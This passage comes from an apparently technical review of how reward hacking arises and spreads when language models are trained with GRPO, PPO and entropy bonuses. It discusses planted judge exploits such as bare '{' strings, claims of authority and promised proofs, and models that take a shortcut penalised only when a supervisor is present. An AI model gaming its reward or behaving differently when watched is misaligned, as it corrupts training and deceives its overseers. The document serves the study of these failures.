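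GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a less likely cause. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. A prompt solved 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight of one solved half the time. Without the division, in the first steps, an accepted exploit would still have had an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

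Prime Intellect found a different pattern when a model had to satisfy a list of writing rules and also earned the hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word took over fastest, in 38 steps, when the rules were impossible to satisfy together. It took 47 steps when the rules were so easy that the model always satisfied them, and 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could gradually get better at satisfying them.

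The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. The word "silver" earns an additional reward, so when every response already satisfies the rules, that word alone determines which response scores higher. Under the judges used by Lyu and colleagues, a correct answer and an accepted exploit earn the same reward, so a policy that already answers correctly gains nothing from the exploit.

Models can also try an exploit more often when the task is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games without training them, and in most cases the models cheated more often as the tasks became harder. A hard prompt may therefore increase both how often a policy tries an exploit and how strongly each success is reinforced.

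The order of the prompts also affects when exploitation starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Exploitation started earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. They suggest that the easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, where fewer correct programs compete with the exploit. Lyu and colleagues instead kept hard and easy problems in separate runs. Their two sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the entire difference between the runs' results.

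### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can predict the first exploit but not necessarily the last. In three of the first four runs in the table, the other exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. A second exploit also took hold in two of the main runs. In all five cases, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first.

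The expected advantage explains the change. The third row of the table, with "{" and "Thought process:", is an example. At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of responses, so a sample of "{" has an expected advantage of about 1.2 and a sample of "Thought process:" about 1.6. But the policy writes "{" almost four times as often, so the initial push towards "{", which is its expected advantage multiplied by its propensity, is nearly three times as strong.

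Suppose "{" then fills most of each group, and the judge accepts about 69% of responses. Another "{" is now an average response, so its expected advantage is about zero. "Thought process:" still has an expected advantage of about 0.37, so training reinforces it whenever the policy writes it. As it spreads, the average acceptance rate rises above 69%, and the expected advantage of "{" becomes negative.

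Similarly, in the small example by Mei and colleagues, the policy first moved towards an action with a reward of 0.9 and later switched to one with a reward of 1.0. One exploit can replace another only if its average reward is higher, which here means that the judge accepts it on more problems. The policy must also keep writing the better exploit.

In the first row of the table, by contrast, the promised proof had disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the run stayed on the claim of authority until the end, even though the judge accepted the promised proof on 90% of problems and the claim of authority on only 61%. If the probability of the promised proof had fallen to 1 in 100,000, for instance, the policy would have produced it only about 0.6 times in the 240 steps after the onset of the claim of authority.

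The promised proof disappeared in the first row's run but took over in the second, even though its starting exposure was higher in the first (1.35 against 0.89). Starting exposure therefore does not explain the difference. With only one or two rewarded samples per step, chance may have decided whether the promised proof survived.

An exploit took hold in 18 of the main and two-exploit runs. In 8 of these, the first exploit had the highest false-positive rate, and no second exploit took hold. In the other 10, the judge would have accepted a different planted exploit more often, and a second exploit took hold in 5 of them. So the first exploit may well be replaced when the policy can produce a better one, but it can also keep better exploits from taking hold for hundreds of steps.

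A policy that has started to use one exploit may still switch to another. Lyu and colleagues mark onset after a rise of only 5 percentage points, when the policy may still be sampling several other exploits. The takeovers after 10 and 20 steps look more like one exploit overtaking another while both were growing. The takeover after 130 steps is better evidence that an established exploit can be replaced.

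Until the policy locks in to one exploit, further training tends to move it towards exploits that the judge accepts more often. Lock-in can last even on a poor exploit, because the low reward does not lead the policy to sample anything better. A 300-step run cannot show how often an exploit that has disappeared would eventually return.

### Planted exploits and natural ones

Planting the exploits made the experiment possible but also made them unusually uniform. The policy memorised specific strings and wrote them at rates that Lyu and colleagues had largely chosen. A natural exploit may vary in wording, appear mostly on certain prompts, or begin as a minor flaw in an otherwise serious answer. Its propensity would then be harder to measure, because someone would first have to recognise the different versions as one exploit.

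Sampling can also miss rare natural exploits. An exploit that appears in none of 4,000 sampled responses could still have a propensity of almost 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, its exposure would be up to 0.19 exploit responses per step. This was far too low for onset within 300 steps, but a longer run might reach onset. No exploit took hold in any of the controls, which also shows how much the results depend on planting.

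The experiments covered one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, integer answers to mathematics problems, and 14 exploit families the researchers already knew. A larger policy might find exploits outside this list, which the detectors would miss. It might also solve more problems correctly, which would raise the acceptance rate an exploit has to beat. No one has measured how either effect changes exposure, so a prediction for a much larger model would be an extrapolation.

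For their programming runs, Deng and colleagues used untuned models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and no planted exploits. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited the loophole. A policy that initially exploited the loophole more often than another sometimes reached onset later. Onset also changed with the order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

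These results limit what we can infer from exposure about timing, but they do not contradict its main use, which is to compare exploits within one run, where the learning rate and prompts are the same for all of them. Deng and colleagues mostly compared the timing of one kind of exploitation across different runs.

One of their observations is harder to reconcile with exposure. In some runs, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most of the bad programs that did so were failed attempts at a real solution. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. If these count as two types of exploit, exposure should have favored the failed attempts, because they had more rewarded samples at the start.

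This is probably because the failed attempts are many different exploits, each specific to a prompt, like the wrong programs in Zhang's runs, whereas hard-coding works wherever the examples are visible and can spread across prompts. Exposure is therefore most useful when it counts responses that the policy learns as one behaviour. The total can be misleading if the responses only share a label.

### How soon a bias is found and how fast it spreads

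LLM judges also score open-ended writing, where exploits are often additions to a real answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores a response against a list of criteria, and a second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is the first score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. This separates gains in quality from gains due to the bonus.

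Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. They tested four biases on each, and the policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations. They defined onset as the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the full reward and the first judge's score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

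| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm or reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

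The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature is more common in successful responses. This makes sense because, if responses with self-praise are usually worse, their lower quality scores cancel part of the bonus and reduce their advantage.

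The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six onsets. The ratio also depends on the period chosen. For the fixed format, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Wang and colleagues do not compare the ratio with each feature's starting propensity, which could explain some of the same differences. They suspect that rarity prevented exploitation in the two remaining combinations.

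Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability from exploitability, which is how fast a policy increases its use of a bias after finding it. In five of the six exploited runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The fixed format spread much more slowly. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the others. Training seems to have started reinforcing the format before the policy could produce it reliably.

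A larger bonus can help a policy find an exploit sooner without making a difficult one any quicker to learn. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on health questions from step 133 to step 70. It also moved the onset for the fixed format from step 316 to step 262, but the format's rise from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps at every bonus size.

CHERRL injected only one bias per run, so it cannot show which of several would win or whether one would replace another. Exploits might also compete differently in that setting. The ones that Lyu and colleagues planted exclude each other, because a response that consists only of "{" cannot also be a promised proof. But a health answer can contain a favoured word, a reassuring phrase and a sentence of self-praise at the same time. If each earned its own bonus, a policy could keep the first exploit and add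 the others.

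## How much is left to chance early in training

Most of the theory so far treats training as if each step followed the average gradient. A real run estimates the gradient from a few hundred or a few thousand responses, and the responses it draws affect what it will draw next. For example, when Lyu and colleagues trained runs with two planted exploits, the promised proof disappeared from one run and took over another, although the judge was the same. If luck often decides which exploit a run settles on, predictions based on exposure can only be rough.

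### Rules that commit too quickly

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares update rules by their committal rate, which describes how fast the combined probability of all other actions would shrink if a policy sampled the same action forever. The rate is α if that probability falls in proportion to 1/t^α after t updates, and infinite if it falls exponentially.

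The critical value is 1. Let ε_t be the probability of all other actions at step t. The chance that the policy never tries any of them is the product

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃) …

which is above zero only if the ε_t have a finite sum. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so a policy whose ε_t shrinks like 1/t will eventually try something else. The sum of 1/t² is finite, so a policy whose ε_t shrinks that fast may never do so. Mei and colleagues prove that a rule with a committal rate above 1 on any inferior action has some chance of missing the best one for good.

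Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. When the policy samples an action with probability p and reward r, the action's logit rises by the step size times r(1 − p), so updates shrink as the action becomes more likely. Mei and colleagues prove that this rule converges in probability to the best action, meaning that the chance of falling short of the best reward by any given margin goes to zero.

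Natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, behaves very differently. With exact gradients, it follows the multiplicative rule, which keeps the odds between equally rewarded responses constant. When the gradient is estimated from a single sample, the update adds the step size times r/p to the sampled action's logit, where r is the reward and p is the action's probability. Because p is at most 1, this increase is always at least the step size times r, even when the action is already likely. The probability of all other actions therefore falls exponentially, and the committal rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that such a policy can converge to any action, even the worst, with positive probability.

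Suppose a policy starts with a 50% chance of choosing each of two exploits, which have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the step size is 1. If the policy draws the worse exploit three times in a row, natural policy gradient raises that exploit's probability to 73%, 84% and then 91%. From the start, the chance that the policy never tries the better exploit is about 24%. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the same three draws raise the probability to 62%, 71% and then 76%, and the chance of never trying the better exploit is zero.

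So the rule that best preserves variety on average is also the most exposed to luck when it works from samples. Mei and colleagues show that a broad class of rules faces this trade-off. Without outside information about which action is best, a rule can be guaranteed to reach the best action only if it converges no faster than 1/t. Faster rules sometimes settle on a worse action, so Mei and colleagues suggest running them several times.

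### What this leaves open for PPO and GRPO

The main theorems cover a single state (here, a single prompt) with one best action and noiseless rewards. Mei and colleagues extend the results to several states but call the lack of noise a significant limitation. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same response to a prompt, its rewards are noiseless for that prompt but not across prompts, because it accepts a string such as "{" on some problems and rejects it on others.

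Mei and colleagues argue that PPO has the same weakness as natural policy gradient, from which it was developed, and that this would explain why its results depend so much on the random seed. This is plausible but unproved. PPO's first update on a batch is an ordinary policy gradient step, without the division by p, and clipping limits the later updates. But Mei and colleagues also prove that dividing the gradient by its length makes the committal rate infinite, and the Adam optimiser, used in many runs, rescales each weight's update in a similar way.

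The baseline also affects which action a run settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with natural policy gradient on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even the worthless action scored above it and became more likely whenever the policy sampled it. With three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worthless action.

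Noise in the gradient cannot fully explain such failures. In a second test, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared a low and a high baseline that gave gradient estimates of equal variance. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline ended on the action worth 0.7, while all the runs that used the high baseline or the policy's average reward as the baseline reached the best action.

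GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which estimates the policy's true average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the true average lets sampled natural policy gradient converge to the best action, because it makes the updates less aggressive. GRPO benefits in a similar way, because when every response in a group uses the same accepted exploit, the update does not strengthen it further.

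But a group like that also doesn't help the policy leave the exploit. Mei and colleagues point out that a policy that never changes has a committal rate of zero, so a low rate does not guarantee a good outcome. The theorems also don't rule out losing an exploit that earns exactly the same reward as its rival, since a policy that loses either one still earns the best reward.

### A race between two exploits

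A rough estimate shows when luck could change which exploit takes hold first. The exploits that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had collected 234 to 804 rewarded samples before onset. Suppose an exploit needs 300 to take off, and each exploit's rewarded samples arrive at random at a constant average rate, called its exposure. Of two exploits, the one with the lower exposure then takes off first if it accounts for at least 300 of their first 599 rewarded samples.

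With exposures of 2.0 and 2.2 per step, each rewarded sample comes from the weaker exploit with a probability of 2.0/4.2, or 47.6%. On average, the weaker exploit supplies 285 of the 599 samples, with a standard deviation of 12, and it reaches 300 about 12% of the time. With exposures of 2 and 4, it supplies 200 on average and practically never reaches 300. The table gives the chance that the weaker exploit wins, including cases where takeoff needs fewer samples.

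| Rewarded samples needed for takeoff | Exposures 2.0 and 2.2 | Exposures 2.0 and 2.6 | Exposures 2.0 and 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12% | Less than 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 30 | 36% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 42% | 28% | 6% |

A higher learning rate should make luck matter more, because each reward moves the policy further and takeoff needs fewer rewards. This is consistent with the failures Chung and colleagues saw at larger step sizes. At 300 samples, luck matters mainly when the exposures are within about 20% of each other.

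The estimate understates the role of luck, because early rewards also make later ones arrive faster. Suppose every reward multiplies an exploit's probability by the same factor, and 300 rewards raise it fivefold. Early luck then saves more time than later luck, and the 12% in the table becomes about 14%. If 300 rewards raise the probability twentyfold, the 12% becomes about 18%. This calculation leaves out the fact that a lucky lead also raises the average reward the other exploit has to beat.

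The six runs with two planted exploits fit the estimate but hardly test it. One exploit always had more than twice the exposure of the other, so luck should not have changed the winner in any run, and it did not. The estimate also implies that the time to collect 300 samples varies by only about 6%, or three to four steps for an onset at step 60. The winners' onsets were at most 10 steps apart in each pair of runs with the same exploits, but Lyu and colleagues tested the policies only every 10 steps, which is too coarse to check a variation that small.

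Luck has much more influence on whether a losing exploit survives. If the policy will write the exploit only 0.6 times on average in the rest of the run, the exploit has a 45% chance of appearing at all, and a single appearance would probably not revive it. The later takeovers were similarly erratic. "Thought process:" took hold 120 steps later in one run than in the other, although its starting exposure was similar in both.

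### What a random seed changes

Repeating an experiment with several random seeds often fails to isolate luck, because the seed changes more than the samples. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the seed also determined how often each exploit appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so differences between those runs reflect both luck and planned changes in propensity. Even in the runs with two exploits, each seed had its own fine-tuned starting policy.

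In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the final hack fraction, which is the share of rewarded answers that used the exploit, varied widely between seeds. When one wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across the ten runs at the selected learning rate. Five runs ended below 0.1, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56.

This spread cannot come from lucky samples, because Li and colleagues calculated each update exactly from the probabilities of all 100 possible answers instead of sampling. The seed determined the transformer's initial weights before supervised training and which string served as the exploit. The ten results therefore show how sensitive training is to differences between starting policies that look alike. A developer who repeats a run from one saved model would not see this kind of variation.

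When each exploit worked on only one problem, the spread between seeds was about a tenth as large. This is probably because the results for 64 separate exploits average out, whereas a universal exploit tends to rise or fall on all the problems together.

Li and colleagues also trained policies using GRPO with sampled answers, which adds randomness from sampling. The hack fraction for the universal exploit rose by 0.66 on average, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 between seeds. Exact training at a learning rate of 0.003 gave a similar average rise of 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Sampling did not visibly widen the spread between seeds, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

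Seeds can matter in larger models too. Mendi and Bent (*Why2Speak*, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Three runs with the same reward differed more from each other than runs with two different rewards did. They conclude that researchers should compare training objectives across independent runs. The same caution applies to claims about exploits that rest on one run per setting.

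### Training on coin flips

Random rewards isolate the role of chance better, because they don't depend on the response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. With rewards unrelated to correctness, the share of solutions that the model wrote as code, without running it, also grew from 65% to over 90%.

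If chance alone had changed the policy, a common habit should have been about as likely to decline as to spread. Shao and colleagues attribute its spread to clipping, which leaves likely tokens more room to gain probability than unlikely ones. If they are right, part of what looks like luck is a bias towards what the policy already does, and that bias would also favour whichever exploit is already most common.

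Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the gains in accuracy. They repeated the training several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without it and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. But entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so clipping may still narrow a policy even if it doesn't make it more accurate.

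Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, however, found that random rewards left accuracy unchanged when the training method used unbiased gradient estimates. They attribute the changes seen in other studies to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The paper leaves the question open.

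Chen and colleagues also derive how strongly coin flips push a policy. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. The total advantage of the correct responses, before division by the standard deviation, is zero on average and has a variance of

n(G − n) / (4G)

The same formula applies to any property, such as using a particular exploit. In a group of 16, the variance is 1 when eight responses have the property, 0.23 when one does, and zero when all or none do. Random pushes are therefore strongest when a policy is evenly split between two behaviors.

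Chen and colleagues find that in a simplified policy with two options and no clipping, random rewards reduce entropy on average if each option has at least 17.6% of the probability. If either option has less, entropy rises on average. Chance can therefore move the policy away from an even split without making it settle on one option.

A frozen judge limits this kind of drift because the random pushes stop once it accepts every response in a group, whereas with coin-flip rewards they continue throughout training. But early in a run, most groups contain both accepted and rejected responses. If the judge accepts two exploits equally often, one can then become more common than the other by chance, in much the same way as with coin flips.

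The clearest evidence that luck affects runs from the same starting model comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained eight copies of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint on arithmetic problems with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5%, and four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight runs was 26.8 points, which means that the other four ended at an average of somewhere between 8% and 17%.

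If about half of all runs make such a jump, three runs with the same settings would all have the same outcome a quarter of the time by chance. Some of the disagreement over random rewards could therefore come from comparing too few runs.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues saved responses from one checkpoint, attached random rewards to them and trained two checkpoints on the same data. They repeated this 16 times. When the responses came from the checkpoint at the end of pre-training, that checkpoint never ended above 9.5%. A slightly later checkpoint trained on the same data reached 80.0% in one run, but the other 15 runs improved by only about 0.4 points on average, which left an average gain of 4.5 points across all 16. A jump was possible only from the later checkpoint, and even there it depended on the random rewards.

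Results also varied between runs with correct rewards. Four runs from the end of pre-training started at 2.5% accuracy and ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. These experiments did not track competing exploits, so they don't show how likely a rerun is to settle on a different exploit.

Chance seems to affect mainly behaviour that the model already has and the prompt brings out. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

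## Entropy bonuses, temperature and rescaled rewards within one run

Developers often push a policy to explore more so that it doesn't settle on one kind of response too soon. They can reward it for uncertainty, sample its responses at a higher temperature, draw more responses per prompt, or give extra reward for rare responses. Any of these methods might keep token entropy up or reveal more exploits, but one effect does not imply the other. Researchers have often measured the effect on entropy but have hardly ever counted the exploits.

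### What an entropy bonus pays for

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the average reward. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − α Σ_y π(y) log π(y)

The derivation for the KL penalty works here too, with exp(R(y)/α) in place of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), so the best policy is

π*(y) = exp(R(y)/α) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R(y)/α) over all possible responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) starts from the same formula.

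An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that picks every token uniformly at random. Its optimum therefore doesn't depend on the starting policy, unlike the optimum under the usual KL penalty. This removes the starting policy's bias toward particular exploits, which helps variety, but it also removes the bias toward readable text.

This matters because there is far more gibberish than text. If N_k responses of kind k all have reward R_k, that kind's share of the best policy's output is proportional to

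N_k exp(R_k/α)

so a kind of response gains from being numerous as well as from being rewarded. Consider responses of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵⁰ possible strings, and the logarithm of that number is 541. Suppose 10⁴⁰ of them (logarithm 92) are good summaries with a reward of 1, and the rest are gibberish with a reward of 0. Gibberish then fills most of the best policy's output if α exceeds 1/(541 − 92), or about 0.002, even though it earns nothing. For responses 100 times as long, the threshold is about 100 times lower.

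With a KL penalty, how often the best policy writes gibberish depends on the total probability of gibberish under the reference model, not on the number of possible gibberish strings. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish once in 10¹² responses, and the reward model scores it one point higher than a good summary. At β = 0.04, the best policy writes gibberish only about 7% as often as good summaries.

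An entropy bonus does not spread the policy evenly over exploits either. Suppose a judge accepts "{" and also accepts every string of 20 random keyboard characters. The best policy writes each of these strings as often as it writes "{". There are about 4 × 10³⁹ of them, so nearly every response is gibberish and exploit entropy is practically zero.

### Over-optimisation without a reference model

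Çağatan and Akgün tested the bonus in RLHF with a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained two Pythia models, with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with human-written summaries. Their bonus replaces the KL penalty, and they divide it by response length, which makes it much weaker than the bonus in the calculation above.

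At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model over-optimised the reward at every entropy coefficient, although runs with a KL penalty did well at that rate. Training was more stable at 10⁻⁷, but the entropy bonus contributed little, since the model still won about 50% of comparisons with the coefficient set to zero. The model won 30% to 35% before reinforcement learning and 50% to 55% after good runs with a KL penalty.

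None of the runs with the larger model beat its starting policy. They over-optimised severely even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Training with a KL penalty gave strong results in the same number of steps at a rate 20 times higher. The larger model still over-optimised when Çağatan and Akgün reduced the limit on policy updates from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001.

Entropy rose in the over-optimised runs, but fell and then stayed stable in the successful ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a policy that drifts into strange text for other reasons would probably become more uncertain too, and the missing KL penalty could explain much of the failure. Their runs that penalised entropy instead of rewarding it provide better evidence. With the penalty, the smaller model no longer over-optimised at 10⁻⁶. The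 larger model either stopped learning or over-optimised anyway, so an entropy penalty can't reliably replace a reference model.

These results are clear evidence that high entropy is not a reliable sign of safety. We can learn little from them about how many exploits the entropy bonus uncovers, because Çağatan and Akgün scored summaries by win rate and did not sort the bad ones into types.

### Robustness to which errors?

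Eysenbach and Levine (2021), whom Çağatan and Akgün cite, make a reasonable counterargument in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They argue that entropy-regularised policies are robust to some errors in the reward. A version of this guarantee for a single prompt can be proved in a few lines.

Let e(y) be the amount by which the frozen reward overrates response y, so that the true reward is R(y) − e(y), and let N be the number of possible responses. Consider all errors that satisfy

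(1/N) Σ_y exp(e(y)/α) ≤ 2

(Any other limit above 1 would change only a constant.) Define q(y) = exp(e(y)/α) / (2N). These values add up to at most 1, so −Σ π log q is at least as large as the policy's entropy, H(π). Rearranging gives

average true reward ≥ Σ_y π(y) R(y) + α H(π) − α log(2N)

The bound is exact for the worst permitted error, so a policy that maximises the entropy-regularised objective also maximises its worst-case true reward.

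How much this guarantee protects against depends on the condition on e. For the same 50-token responses with α = 0.01, it covers an error of about 5.4 points on any single string, which is more than enough for an exploit that consists of one fixed phrase. But gibberish makes up nearly all possible strings, and the guarantee covers an error of only about 0.007 points when the error applies to all gibberish.

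A KL penalty gives the same kind of guarantee, except that the average in the condition weights each response by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model writes gibberish once in 10¹² responses, the guarantee at β = 0.04 covers errors of up to about 1.1 points on it. An entropy bonus protects against large errors on a few strings, but reward models also make errors on enormous numbers of strings that no sensible model would write. Eysenbach and Levine's argument is therefore compatible with the failed summarisation runs.

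*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPPO, a method against reward hacking that the paper connects with entropy. The method uses the energy loss in a language model's last layer, which is roughly how much the size of the model's internal activations shrinks there. This loss grows during RLHF, and grows excessively when the policy exploits the reward. EPPO computes the energy loss of the current policy and of the starting policy on the same prompt, and subtracts from the reward a penalty that increases with the difference.

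Miao and colleagues found that EPPO reduced reward hacking across several models and tasks, and showed that it can be interpreted as a form of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. But EPPO's penalty measures change from the starting policy, which a plain entropy bonus does not. Its success is therefore weak evidence for entropy bonuses and somewhat better evidence for using the starting policy as a reference point. EPPO is also designed to keep the policy away from exploits, so it seems poorly suited to finding more of them.

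### Holding entropy at a chosen level

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to use even when the goal is only to keep entropy up. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers training on mathematics and code with checkable answers, reports that in preliminary runs a coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test accuracy. In later runs from a partly trained model, coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 all made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down, and larger coefficients did so sooner. That model's responses were thousands of tokens long, so even the smallest coefficient was far above the level at which the best policy under the combined reward and bonus would produce mostly random text.

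The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, compares two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy fell when the data was all mathematics and exploded when it also included code. Mistral dropped the bonus and instead raised the upper limit on policy updates.

An alternative is to adjust the coefficient during the run. The Skywork developers set a target entropy of 0.2. They raised the coefficient by 0.005 after each step where entropy was below the target and lowered it when entropy was above. They also switched the bonus off whenever entropy exceeded the target. This kept entropy at around 0.2 or higher through all stages of training while accuracy improved.

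Changing the advantages directly to encourage exploration can make entropy fall faster. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term to the advantage that is larger for tokens where the policy is uncertain. Hao and colleagues point out that training changes entropy most at those tokens, in whichever direction entropy is already moving. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two methods of this type, entropy fell faster than with ordinary GRPO once it had begun to decline. Their method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and gives less weight to tokens with very large changes.

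Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, propose two controllers. REPO adjusts the advantages to keep entropy near a target, and ADAPO adjusts the upper and lower limits on updates separately. Both kept responses diverse throughout training, and the resulting models were better at learning a further task. Accuracy was more closely related to entropy over the whole run than to entropy at the end. Part of the usual entropy collapse came from rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes the computed update ratio too large on average, so increases in probability hit the upper limit too early. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) controls entropy by changing the temperature used for accepted samples, though its theory covers only small changes from a temperature of 1.

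Developers can now keep token entropy roughly where they want it. All these methods are meant to improve answers to mathematics, programming or agent tasks, and none of the experiments measured the number of reward exploits. If the judge is flawed, a controller could meet its entropy target while the policy only varies the wording of one exploit.

Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, try to preserve the starting policy's abilities by replacing the usual KL penalty with divergences that become large when the policy stops producing outputs the starting policy produced. They compute these divergences from samples of the starting policy. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over many attempts. The method might also keep a moderately common exploit alive after another had taken over, but it would be very unlikely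 to reveal one that the starting policy almost never produced.

The policy can also exploit the bonus itself. *CDE* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus for responses that are improbable under the policy, and caps it at a fraction of the original reward because an uncapped bonus could favour improbable but poor text. The cap works against gibberish only if the judge rejects it, because gibberish that the judge accepts earns the full reward and therefore qualifies for the bonus too.

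### An entropy bonus against a known exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play small grid games presented as text. A program computed both the visible reward used for training and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. The reward was fixed and the exploits were easy to recognise, although the setup used no reward model or LLM judge.

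In one game, a boat should complete laps of a track, and the visible reward is given for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. They had settled on this exploit even though completing laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50.

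With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models ended on the same exploits as before, and the training curves were indistinguishable from those without a bonus. A coefficient of 0.1 produced incoherent text and large negative rewards. The two values are a factor of ten apart and Çağatan and Zhao omit the curves, so a value in between might have worked better. Still, if an entropy bonus can't move a policy from an exploit to an honest strategy with a higher reward, it is unlikely to reveal a range of exploits.

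Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the game requires sticking with a different route, while the entropy bonus only adds variation to individual tokens. They also tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move. In a game that penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, the models explored more at first, but they settled on the shortcut as before once they found it.

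### Sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature changes which responses the policy writes without changing the reward function. The software divides the logits by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities, so a token's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ). A τ above 1 shifts probability from likely tokens to rare ones.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy was either extremely low from the start or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning later stagnated. At 1.0, entropy started higher and the model learned more, but entropy "still eventually converges". In the plotted comparison, adaptive control held entropy near 0.2, so the curves can't show how long the higher temperature alone would have delayed collapse.

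The best temperature varies between set-ups. In *T1* (2025), another project on mathematical reasoning, training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. A temperature of 1.2 worked better, but much higher values made results worse.

The update law explains why temperature delays collapse without preventing it. Suppose the software uses the same temperature for sampling and for computing updates, and treat exploits A and B as single tokens with sampling probabilities q_A and q_B. Then

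d/dt log(q_A / q_B) = (q_A a_A − q_B a_B) / τ²

where a is the advantage. This is the law for temperature 1, slowed by a factor of τ². The policy can make up for any temperature by spreading its logits further apart, and the reward gives it a reason to do so.

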